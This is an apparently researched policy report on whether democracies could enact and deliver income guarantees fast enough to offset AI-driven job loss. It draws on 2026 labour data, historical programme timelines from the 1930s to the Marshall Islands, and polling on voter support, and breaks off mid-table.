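# Can Democracies Enact Large-Scale Income Guarantees Fast Enough to Match Job Loss from AI?

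## What an income guarantee is and why timing matters

An income guarantee is a public programme that assures people a minimum income whether or not they have a job. Most cash support in the United States instead goes to people who aren't expected to work, such as pensioners, or to people who have a job or recently lost one. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in income guarantees because machines that can do a large share of paid work could leave many working-age people without wages for a long time.

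Suppose several million Americans lost their earnings within two or three years and new jobs appeared more slowly. Their government would have to choose a type of payment, pass a law, find the money and get it into bank accounts before those people ran out of other means of support. In most states, unemployment insurance, which states pay under federal rules to people who have lost a job, lasts at most 26 weeks. After that, workers would have only their household's savings, which is all that those who don't qualify would have from the start.

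### The main forms of support

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no work requirement and no means test. A negative income tax is a payment that is largest at zero income and shrinks as earnings rise. If G is the payment at zero income and t is the share of each earned dollar that the government takes back, a person who earns E receives G − tE, until the payment reaches zero. A guaranteed minimum income tops up a person's income to a fixed floor. In effect it is a negative income tax with t = 1, because each dollar earned below the floor reduces the benefit by a dollar.

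An AI dividend pays every citizen from a public share of AI companies' profits or stock, so its size depends on how well the companies do, not on what recipients need. Extended unemployment insurance makes existing unemployment benefits larger or longer-lasting. It is a guarantee only in a loose sense, since it ends on a set date and goes only to people who lost a job.

The main rival to cash is the job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues for the closely related goal of full employment. In an essay that Irwin and Brown summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), he proposed spending the revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues in part that full employment gives workers bargaining power, because those with several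 offers can demand better pay and conditions. Supporters of UBI make a similar claim for cash, because it lets workers turn down bad offers.

A hypothetical example shows how much these forms differ. Two customer-service workers each earn $4,000 a month. Their firm replaces one with an AI system and keeps the other.

| Form | Assumed rule | Dismissed worker, per month | Employed worker, per month |
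|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $1,000 to every adult | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Negative income tax | $1,000 at zero earnings, less 50 cents per dollar earned | $1,000 | $0 |
| Guaranteed minimum income | Top-up to $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| AI dividend | $100 to every citizen | $100 | $100 |
| Extended unemployment insurance | Half the former wage for one year | $2,000, then nothing | $0 |
| Job guarantee | Public job at $2,400 | $2,400, in return for full-time work | $0 |

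The employed worker keeps the $4,000 wage in every row, but under a UBI may pay much of the extra $1,000 back in the taxes that fund it. The negative income tax and the guaranteed minimum income both pay the dismissed worker $1,000 a month until the worker finds a part-time job at $800 a month. The negative income tax then pays $600, for a total of $1,400. The guaranteed minimum income pays $200, so the total stays at $1,000.

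For someone on a middling wage, unemployment insurance pays more than a UBI of this size while the benefits last, and with the UBI their income would still fall by three quarters. A graduate who has never found a job would get nothing from unemployment insurance but the full $1,000 from a UBI. That case matters because the clearest signs of AI's effect on the labour market so far concern people whom firms did not hire.

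### Five steps and two delays

Political feasibility is the chance that a government can enact a policy, carry it out and keep it, given who holds power and under what rules. It depends on more than the policy's popularity or a count of votes in the Senate. For an income guarantee, politicians have to agree on a form, pass it, fund it, deliver it and keep it. Success at one step can make another harder. A UBI has the simplest eligibility rule but is very expensive. Extending unemployment insurance costs less but leaves out graduates who haven't yet held a job.

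An income guarantee reaches people after two delays. The enactment lag is the time from a recognised need to a signed law, and the delivery lag is the time from the signed law to money in people's hands. The enactment lag begins with recognition because legislators who see no emergency do not start work on a law, however many people have already lost jobs. The argument over timing therefore starts with the labour market figures.

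### The labour market in November 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when the consensus forecast was a gain of 90,000, and revisions cut another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, as Lichtenberg reported in *Welcome to the new zero* (2026).

Payrolls and unemployment can fall in the same month. The two figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, and can diverge for a month by chance. The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so it can also fall when people stop looking. According to the household survey, the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November while employment rose by 22,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by about 200,000, mostly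 because people had stopped looking.

Economists call the monthly job growth that keeps the unemployment rate steady "breakeven". Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that it peaked at about 250,000 in 2023 and averaged about −3,000 from August to December 2025, a drop they tied to lower immigration. Bank of America estimates it at about 20,000, and Oxford Economics, a consultancy, at about 50,000. By any of these estimates, a month of flat payrolls is no longer the sign of trouble it would have been three years ago.

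It is less clear whether the labour force has been shrinking for longer than a month. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that it fell by 1 million over the year. The economist Guy Berger disputes this in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, which leaves a break in the series. An experimental bureau series that smooths out the break shows growth of 337,000, still a sharp slowdown from more than 1 million the year before.

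Professional opinion on the November jobs report ranged from "awesomely strong" (Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics) to "shockingly weak" (Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union). *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that about 6.9 million people were unemployed, down from 7.8 million a year earlier. About 1.9 million of them had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, longer than regular unemployment benefits last in most states. Their share of the unemployed has risen to 28%, though Berger points out that this is because short-term unemployment has fallen, not because more people are out of work long-term.

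These totals do not show mass displacement, meaning large numbers of people losing jobs, hours or pay to machines. Layoffs in September were 1% of payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, as Lichtenberg noted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

### AI and the hiring of young workers

Breaking the employment totals down by age and occupation shows a pattern that may well be due to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15%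 in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the exposed occupations relative to the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so roughly half of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines occurred in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

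Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this as proof that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they control for exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites similar findings on young workers in the US and the UK. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but it was unrelated to which firms had adopted AI, according to the review in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied US graduates aged 22 to 25 in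 the summer of 2026, when any effect on new entrants should have been the largest so far. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching did not change the result.

These findings are compatible. When a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, this reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The graduate is worse off, perhaps considerably over a career, but would not appear in benefit claims.

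Irwin and Brown reported a broader estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers count 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would imply. AI does not account for the whole shortfall, and the researchers also cite higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring.

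### No emergency yet, or time to prepare

Many observers see no emergency. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects work to shift towards checking and supervising what AI produces. The writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, including wanting people to boss around. Official forecasters are not alarmed either. The Congressional Budget Office expects unemployment of 4.5% in 2027.

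Economists at Goldman Sachs think the same figures reflect a delay, and they expect low hiring and low firing to last about one more year before AI displacement has a larger impact. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated in October 2026 that the AI transition could displace up to 9% of workers, and found that automation eliminates few jobs in a healthy economy and many more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards.

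The first view fits the evidence for 2026 better. It is less useful as a guide to policy, because a programme that takes a long time to enact and deliver has to begin before the totals change.

### Three speeds of job loss

How early it has to begin depends on the pace. Forecasts differ enormously on this, and three speeds span most of the range.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expect job losses to be gradual and spread over decades. They forecast that labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025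 to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% in 2050, with nearly half of the decline in the first five years. AI would account for roughly half of the total decline, or about 10 million jobs.

Fast displacement takes three to five years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) covers three levels of disruption to US jobs that Anthropic outlined in September 2026. The extreme level, which is a scenario and not a prediction, has unemployment reaching nearly 12% by 2030, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), in *Anthropic预测极端情况下AI或令美国失业率逼近12%* (2026).

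Abrupt displacement would happen within a year, but little evidence supports it. The closest forecast is the early end of Amodei's range, one year after his prediction. That date, May 2026, has passed, and unemployment is now 4.0%. Abrupt displacement is still possible because, as Goldman points out, employers may use a recession to make in months the cuts they have put off for years.

To compare the three, we assume a constant labour force of about 171 million, job losses spread evenly over time, and a total of 18 months for enactment and delivery. The labour force figure is calculated from 6.9 million unemployed people and Berger's more exact unemployment rate of 4.03%. The 18 months is only illustrative.

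| Speed | Forecast or scenario | Additional people without work | Average per year | Out of work before the first payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Karger and colleagues: rapid AI progress, to 2050 | 10 million | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Fast | Anthropic's extreme case: nearly 12% unemployment by 2030 | 14 million | 3.4 million | 5 million |
| Abrupt | Low end of Amodei's range, 10% unemployment, reached in one year | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

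If jobs disappeared at the slow speed, a legislature could fail at its first attempt, try again after the next election and still reach most of the people affected. At the abrupt speed, everyone affected would lose their earnings at least six months before the first payment, and those dismissed in the first weeks would wait almost a year and a half.

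## How long earlier income programmes took to reach people

Governments have taken from one week to more than four years to start paying people after passing a law. During fast or abrupt job loss, a difference that large would determine who gets help. Much of the difference comes from legislators' choices about how to pay people and for how long.

### Relief and pensions in the Depression

The US stock market crashed in October 1929, and for more than three years unemployed Americans depended mostly on cities, states and charities. In July 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, gained authority to make relief loans to states, according to the Social Security Administration's *Chronology*. Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, and in his first week he and his aide Harry Hopkins planned a system of relief grants, according to Davis (2022) in *Federal Emergency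 Relief Administration*. The Federal Emergency Relief Act, which provided $500 million, became law on 12 May, and Hopkins approved the first grants less than two weeks later.

Hopkins could move that quickly because states and cities already ran relief offices that could find and pay recipients. The federal government gave them more than $1 billion in the first year, according to VCU Libraries' *Origins of the State and Federal Public Welfare Programs*. The Federal Emergency Relief Administration's *Unemployment Relief Census* (1934) counted every family on public relief in October and found that about a tenth of the population was receiving it.

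The first grants under *The Federal Emergency Relief Act of 1933* (1933), in which the U.S. Congress declared an emergency, came less than three months after Roosevelt's inauguration but three years and seven months after the 1929 crash. Need had been growing all that time. According to Social Security Administration figures, relief spending in 116 urban areas was nine times as high in January 1933 as in January 1929. Spending more than tripled over the next year, although some of that increase probably came from a separate programme of winter jobs.

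Old-age pensions took longer, despite a much louder campaign. In early 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, proposed in a letter to a local newspaper that the federal government pay $200 a month to every American aged 60 or over. That was about twice what the average working American made (DeWitt 2010, *The Development of Social Security in America*). Recipients would have to spend the money within a month, and a 2% tax on transactions would fund the plan. Townsend's supporters formed 8,000 clubs with two million members at their peak, or roughly one in ten older Americans (UCI 2024, *The Townsend Plan*). Economists estimated that the benefits would take half of the nation's income (Social Security Administration, *The Townsend Plan Movement*).

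Roosevelt thought the plan unworkable, but he told his labour secretary, Frances Perkins, that "the Congress can't stand the pressure of the Townsend Plan" unless the government had a real old-age insurance system to offer. The quotation comes from Perkins's book, published eleven years after the law, so hindsight may have affected the exact words. Still, it fits the sequence of events, in which a mass movement demanded an enormous programme and the administration offered a smaller one that Congress could accept.

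In June 1934, President Roosevelt appointed a committee to design the US Social Security programme. The bill reached Congress on 17 January 1935. It passed the House by 372 votes to 33 and the Senate by 77 to 6, then stalled for about a month over whether firms with their own pension plans could opt out. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August. Seven months from bill to law was reasonably fast for a programme of that size, but the law set the first monthly benefits for January 1942.

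Congress later brought the date forward by two years. Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont, received the first monthly cheque, for $22.54, on 31 January 1940, nearly four and a half years after the signing. The maximum benefit that year was $41.20 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), or about a fifth of what Townsend had asked for.

Administration explains only part of that wait. *Administering Social Security* recounts that the new Social Security Board had less than 17 months to build a national system of wage records before payroll taxes began in January 1937. The Board managed this, with post offices handing out application forms from late November 1936 and clerks entering the 25 millionth name by mid-March. Legislators chose to wait the other three years because they wanted workers to earn their benefits through contributions and a reserve to build up before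 payments began. In the meantime, workers who turned 65 got a single lump sum. The first was 17 cents, paid to Ernest Ackerman, a Cleveland streetcar motorman who had worked one day under the system.

The programme also covered only about half of workers at first. It excluded farm workers, domestic workers and the self-employed. It also excluded anyone already 65, and so most of the people Townsend had been campaigning for. Coverage was still around 60% of workers in 1950 and reached 83% in 1955, twenty years after the law passed.

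The same law contained a much faster programme, Old-Age Assistance, which gave states federal money for means-tested pensions. Thirty states already had some form of these pensions in 1935. The first cheques under the law's assistance programmes went out in five states on 13 February 1936, six months after the signing. They could have gone out sooner, but in August 1935 Senator Huey Long blocked the funding bill with a filibuster, speaking until there was no time left to vote. Congress did not supply the money until 11 February, two days before the cheques went out. By the end of June, 36 states and the District of Columbia were receiving federal grants for at least one of the law's three kinds of assistance.

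The same president and Congress enacted welfare pensions and Social Security on the same date, so the two offer about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of income programmes. Welfare pensions took six months to start paying people, and Social Security took 53. As late as 1950, according to DeWitt, more older Americans received welfare pensions than Social Security.

Unemployment insurance, now the main support for Americans who lose a job, began as slowly as the pensions did. Wisconsin enacted the first state law in January 1932, but no worker received a cheque until August 1936.

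### Britain after the Beveridge Report

British national insurance followed a similar course, taking more than five years to go from proposal to full operation. In December 1942 William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, published a report proposing that everyone of working age pay weekly contributions and receive benefits in unemployment, sickness and old age. The report sold in huge numbers, but Winston Churchill's wartime coalition would not commit to legislating before the war ended. Labour won the election of July 1945 and introduced its bill the following January. The National Insurance Act became law on 1 August 1946, and the full system started on 5 July 1948. A single adult out of work received 26 shillings a week, about a fifth of the average wage of a male manual worker.

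Britain paid the first benefits five years and seven months after the Beveridge Report. Social Security took almost exactly as long, counting from Roosevelt's message to Congress in June 1934 to Ida May Fuller's cheque. The Second World War explains some of the British delay, but the law was signed after the war and the new system still took another 23 months to start.

Britain began paying existing pensioners the reform's higher rate in October 1946, about two months after the law passed and before the rest of the reform took effect. It could do this early because it was already paying them and only had to change the amount.

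### The pandemic payments of 2020

In the spring of 2020, three large democracies got money to tens of millions of people in weeks. In the United States, President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, the main relief bill, six days later. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and Trump signed it on 27 March. It gave most adults $1,200, a little under 30% of the median full-time worker's monthly pay. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the signing, and by early June the government had sent some 159 million payments. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, already had bank details for a large share of the recipients.

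On 20 March Rishi Sunak, then Britain's finance minister, promised that the government would pay 80% of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Parliament passed the necessary powers five days later. Employers could file claims from 20 April, for wages going back to the start of March, and by 3 May they had claimed for 6.3 million jobs. The scheme had an effect before it paid any money, because many firms kept people on the payroll from the day of the announcement, trusting that the money would come. Sunak could make such a promise because his party had a large majority in the House of Commons, whereas an American president can't usually be that sure of Congress.

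Brazil had the harder job, because many of the people who needed help worked informally and appeared on no payroll. Its Congress added emergency aid to a bill that had been pending since 2017. Ministers first offered 200 reais a month, then agreed to 600 after bargaining with legislators. This was 57% of the minimum wage, and single mothers received double. President Bolsonaro signed the law on 2 April, and a state-owned bank made the first payments on 9 April. The government paid many recipients through its existing register of poor households and enrolled others through a phone app. By mid-year, more than 60 million people had received money.

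### Iran and the Marshall Islands

Iran's cash transfer suggests that authoritarian governments do not necessarily move faster than democratic ones. In 2008 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad proposed to raise the country's very low energy prices (petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre) and return much of the revenue to households as cash. Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011) give a detailed chronology in *Iran*. Parliament took up the plan in late 2008, with a planned start in March 2009, but some members worried that the cash would help Ahmadinejad win re-election that June. The law passed in January 2010. The next start date, in March 2010, was also missed, partly because nobody had settled who would get the money or how much.

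Banks then opened an estimated 16 million new accounts. The government began depositing the money in October 2010 but froze it until the night of 19 December, when energy prices rose by up to 20 times. Around 61 million people, 80% of the population, could then spend it. This was 11 months after the law and about two years after the first parliamentary debate. Farzin was the deputy minister in charge of the reform, so the dates are more trustworthy than the praise for officials' preparation.

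According to *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019), Iran's government first tried to pay only the bottom 70% and sorted households into three groups by income and assets. So many people objected to their group that officials gave up and paid everyone the same amount. The last delay was partly deliberate, because the law capped the revenue that the government could raise in the first year. By waiting until the final quarter, it could fit most of a year's price increases into three months and pay $45 a person each month instead of about $17.

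Iran's cash transfer came to two-thirds of the minimum wage for a household of average size. The Economic Research Forum (2017) puts it at 28% of median spending per person. The weak banking system was only a limited obstacle. Salehi-Isfahani, Stucki and Deutschmann (2015), in *The Reform of Energy Subsidies in Iran*, found that rural families took part in greater numbers than urban ones, despite having less access to banks. They argue that the cash was the key to the reform's success. Inflation later wiped out most of the transfer's value.

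The Marshall Islands, a Pacific democracy of about 42,000 people, began paying its resident citizens a basic income in November 2025. President Hilda Heine had first promised it for October 2024 (Evans 2026, *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*), so it started 13 months late. Johnson, in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*, describes the programme as two years in the making.

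The Marshall Islands funds its payments from a trust fund that the United States finances under a treaty, the Compact of Free Association. A committee of American and Marshallese members approved the payment plan in August 2025, and its American members can in effect block any decision, according to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The country's social security agency, which already paid pensions, had enrolled 33,119 people by the end of September and handed out the first cheques, for $201.92, on 26 November, three months after the approval, Johnson reported in *Enrā week in RMI*. By August 2026 the quarterly payment was reaching 40,714 people, according to Nematova and Ryu's *Beyond Cash*.

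The payments are small for recipients, at about 6% of the average formal wage, but very large for the government, at 8.1% of GDP. The first year's budget was a fixed amount divided equally, so every new registration reduced everyone's share, and the World Bank has been topping up payments to restore them to the original level, as the Marianas Business Journal reported. In 2026 the RMI Compact Trust Fund Committee approved a larger sum of $32.5 million. Few governments have a foreign-funded trust worth several times GDP, so the case provides limited evidence about larger countries.

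### The timetable

| Programme | Crisis or proposal | Bill | Law | First payment | Broad coverage | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal relief | Oct 1929 | Mar 1933 | 12 May 1933 | Late May 1933, to states | Oct 1933 | Set locally | Temporary |
| US Old-Age Assistance | Jun 1934 | 17 Jan 1935 | 14 Aug 1935 | Feb 1936 | Mid-1936 | Set by states | No end date |
| US Social Security pensions | Jun 1934 | 17 Jan 1935 | 14 Aug 1935 | 31 Jan 1940 | 1955, 83% of workers insured | Under a quarter of average income | No end date |
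| British national insurance | Dec 1942 | Jan 1946 | 1 Aug 1946 | 5 Jul 1948 | 5 Jul 1948 | A fifth of a male manual wage | No end date |
| US direct payments | 13 Mar 2020 | 19 Mar 2020 | 27 Mar 2020 | Mid-Apr 2020 | Early Jun 2020 | Just under 30% of a month's median full-time pay | One payment |
| British furlough scheme | 20 Mar 2020 | 19 Mar 2020 | 25 Mar 2020 | Late Apr 2020 | Early May 2020 | 80% of wages, with a cap | Temporary |
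| Brazilian emergency aid | 20 Mar 2020 | Mar 2020, using a 2017 bill | 2 Apr 2020 | 9 Apr 2020 | Mid-2020 | 57% of the minimum wage | Temporary |
| Iranian cash transfer | 2008 | Late 2008 | Jan 2010 | 19 Dec 2010 | 19 Dec 2010 | 28% of median spending per person | No end date |
| Marshall Islands basic income | About late 2023 | Treaty ratified Mar 2024 | Plan approved Aug 2025 | 26 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | 6% of the average formal wage | No end date |

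In Anthropic's extreme scenario, about 3.4 million more Americans are out of work each year. If Congress and the tax agency acted as quickly as they did in 2020, about 300,000 of those people would lose their jobs before the first payment. If payments took 20 months to begin, as Old-Age Assistance did after Roosevelt's message, nearly 6 million would. If they took as long as Social Security pensions, all 14 million people in the scenario would be out of work before anyone received a cheque.

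### What the fast programmes had in common

The three pandemic programmes responded to a sudden shock that was nobody's fault. Governments had ordered many workplaces to close, so it was hard to argue that the people affected should look for another job. The programmes used existing records and payment systems, which covered at least a large part of the population. They were also set to expire soon, so legislators who would never have supported a permanent benefit could vote for them.

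Federal relief in 1933 fits only some of this description. It used existing offices and had a two-year limit, but the Depression was more than three years old, and Americans could blame it on the previous president and the banks, among others. The sudden event was a change of government. Roosevelt had won by a landslide and his party held large majorities in both houses, which removed most of the obstacles in Congress. An election can therefore provide the shock, but voters have to wait until one is held.

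An existing payment system seems to shorten the delay before people are paid more than any other factor, even for programmes with no end date. Old-Age Assistance payments waited only for funding, the increase in British pensions took two months, and the Marshall Islands took three months after the plan was approved. Iran had to open millions of bank accounts and took 11 months, though part of that delay was tactical.

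The slowest programmes, Social Security, British national insurance and Wisconsin's unemployment insurance, also all relied on contributions from workers or employers, which take time to collect. By contrast, the federal government could borrow to pay for relief in 1933 and for the cheques of 2020. An AI dividend could be slow to reach people, as Social Security was, if the government first has to acquire shares in AI companies and then wait for them to produce enough income. The Marshallese trust fund could pay quickly because it already held years of American money.

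It is harder to say how much an end date shortens the enactment lag. The temporary programmes became law much faster, but they all came during emergencies, which could also explain the speed. Taiwan provides some evidence that the end date matters by itself. It paid every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025 (Prochazka, 2026, *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*), though neither year had anything like the disruption of 2020. The government presented the second payment as protection against American tariffs. Santens (2026, *ITSA Newsletter*) reports that the 2027 budget includes another NT$10,000 for every resident, this time as an "AI dividend". Prochazka and Santens both campaign for basic income, but Prochazka complains that Taiwan keeps approving one-off payments without making them permanent.

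### Whether slow job loss would produce the same speed

Job loss from AI has no starting date, and if it came slowly it would probably lack most of these advantages. In 2020, weekly unemployment claims rose within days to levels that nobody could dispute. But in late 2026, unemployment was low and economists still disagreed about whether AI explained the shortage of jobs for young programmers. Legislators who want to wait for better evidence can cite respected researchers who agree with them.

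Blame would also be a problem, because nobody profited from closing restaurants in 2020, but firms that replace workers with AI do it to save money. Those firms and the AI companies have reasons to dispute how many jobs are being lost, and others will say that displaced workers should retrain. Anger at the companies could help an income guarantee, as anger at the banks helped Roosevelt, but it would also turn the bill into a fight over who pays. The CARES Act passed the Senate 96 to 0 partly because Congress avoided that fight by borrowing the money.

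The United States can still send money through the tax system, and state unemployment offices can reach people who have been laid off. But no agency keeps a list of the graduates whom firms decided not to hire, the group that shows the clearest signs of harm from AI so far.

A programme set to end within months might be the easiest way to begin, even though it does not suit someone whose occupation has disappeared. Sunak first announced the British scheme for three months, but it ran until September 2021. Brazil extended its aid several times, at lower rates. However, each extension needs a new decision, and political support can fade as people become less alarmed.

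The decline of manufacturing may be the closest American precedent for slow and disputed job loss. Factory employment fell by about a third between 2000 and 2010 as imports grew and plants automated, and two recessions sped up the losses. Congress expanded a programme of retraining and extended benefits for workers who lost jobs to trade, but it did not create a general income guarantee. If AI displaces workers in a similar way, the pandemic timetable is almost irrelevant. It would be relevant if the job cuts came in a recession, because unemployment would then rise quickly enough to resemble an emergency, whatever the cause.

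### The proposals that never paid anyone

The table makes governments look better than they are because all nine programmes in it eventually paid people. Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income in 2016, with only 23.1% in favour (Prochazka 2026, *How basic income became impossible to ignore*). President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income failed in the Senate. Neither plan has a first payment date, so neither can raise the average delay. If more than half of all serious proposals fail, there is no median time from proposal to payment across all of them.

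The same problem weakens the list of conditions for speed, which is based on what successful programmes had in common. A fair test would include crises in which those conditions were present and no money followed. The early Depression comes close. Between 1930 and 1932 the shock was obvious and local relief offices already existed, yet Washington provided no general relief grants. Having a way to pay people did not ensure that the federal government would fund the payments.

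Townsend's plan also failed. His movement had two million members, and by the late 1930s more than 100 members of Congress had joined a caucus supporting the plan, but Congress never enacted it. The organisation continued in some form until at least the early 1980s, nearly fifty years after his letter to the newspaper.

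## Which forms of income support voters accept

Most American voters accept the idea of giving public money to people who lose work to AI, especially if AI companies pay for it. But they prefer programmes that offer jobs or training, and their support for a universal basic income varies a lot with how the question is worded. It therefore matters which version of an income guarantee voters like and what a government would give up by choosing it.

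### A test of 79 policies

The broadest test so far comes from CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, and its polling partner, Blue Rose Research. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies, including retraining, a national fund that would invest on the public's behalf, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

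Respondents read one very short argument for a policy and one against it, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Because nobody could remain undecided, a score of +40 means that 70% were in favour and 30% against, and a score of +15 means that 57.5% were in favour and 42.5% against.

The opposing argument makes this a harder test than an ordinary poll, since an unfamiliar idea can poll well until somebody criticises it. The argument is still much milder than months of hostile advertising. Forcing a choice also makes people with no opinion count as supporters or opponents.

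After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more support than opposition, 48 scored at least +15, and the top dozen scored at least +40. Labour-market policies did clearly better than the other three groups (income support, taxation and public ownership). CSAIP lists retraining, compensation for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a stronger safety net among the popular policies. But it warns that some policies large enough to address severe job loss "face an uphill battle" with the public.

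Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 won a majority, compared with 30 of the 31 that didn't mention it. CSAIP included the second group as benchmarks, and many were probably familiar ideas, so the comparison can't show that the word "AI" puts people off. It does suggest that worry about AI is not enough to make a new programme popular.

### Jobs against cash

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans whether the government should give priority to creating well-paid jobs for people who lose theirs to AI or to direct income support. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 54% preferred jobs, 17% preferred income support, and 15% wanted neither. Jobs led by 57% to 21% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and by 51% to 13% among Trump voters.

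Blue Rose also tests campaign videos for their effect on support for Democrats, so there is reason for some caution about its choice of questions. The wording of this question favoured jobs, because it offered a choice between "good-paying jobs" and money for "basic needs". Respondents who expected the job to pay more had a financial reason to choose it, whatever they thought about the value of work.

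An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that respondents preferred a job guarantee to a UBI. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards a UBI, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs.

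Yet a plurality of the same respondents thought every citizen should own an equal part of the robots and AI systems, and even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. More Trump voters, too, favored broad sharing than private ownership. Many Americans seem to distinguish between a payment for not working, which they dislike, and a return on something they partly own.

Cash gets much more support when pollsters ask about each programme separately. In July 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, tested four programmes, each funded by a tax on AI companies. Support was 74% for job training, 74% for job creation, 70% for expanded unemployment insurance and 59% for a UBI. That 59% is compatible with the 17% in the Blue Rose poll, because many people who would put jobs first would also accept a UBI. The 59% is more useful to a legislator deciding whether a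 UBI is too risky to vote for, but first choices matter more if a UBI and a jobs programme have to compete for the same money.

Cash can even be voters' first choice. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes another poll from July 2026, in which nearly every group most favoured a direct payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The exception was the youngest adults, who leaned towards public ownership, share transfers and retraining. A cheque was the obvious answer to Just Capital's question, which was how to share the wealth that AI creates. Blue Rose had asked how to protect people from losing their jobs, which made a job the obvious answer.

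The same reversal appeared within a single international survey. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,041 people online in 64 countries. Two-thirds were under 35, so they do not represent any country's voters. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But 67% chose cash sent straight to people when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources. The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them, since 56% distrusted their own government. Another possible reason is that a global fund has no schools or hospitals of its own, so cash is the natural way for it to help.

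### How wording changes the result

Older polls found Americans divided over basic income. In 2017 Gallup asked about a universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, working or not, a question reproduced in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Support is higher in several newer polls that mention a tax on technology companies. One came from the pollster Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and appears in a Western Journal article hostile to the idea. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports on a poll that let 1,000 people choose as many policies as they liked.

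| Poll | Who would receive money | Who would pay | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2017 | Workers who lose jobs to AI | Not stated | 48% |
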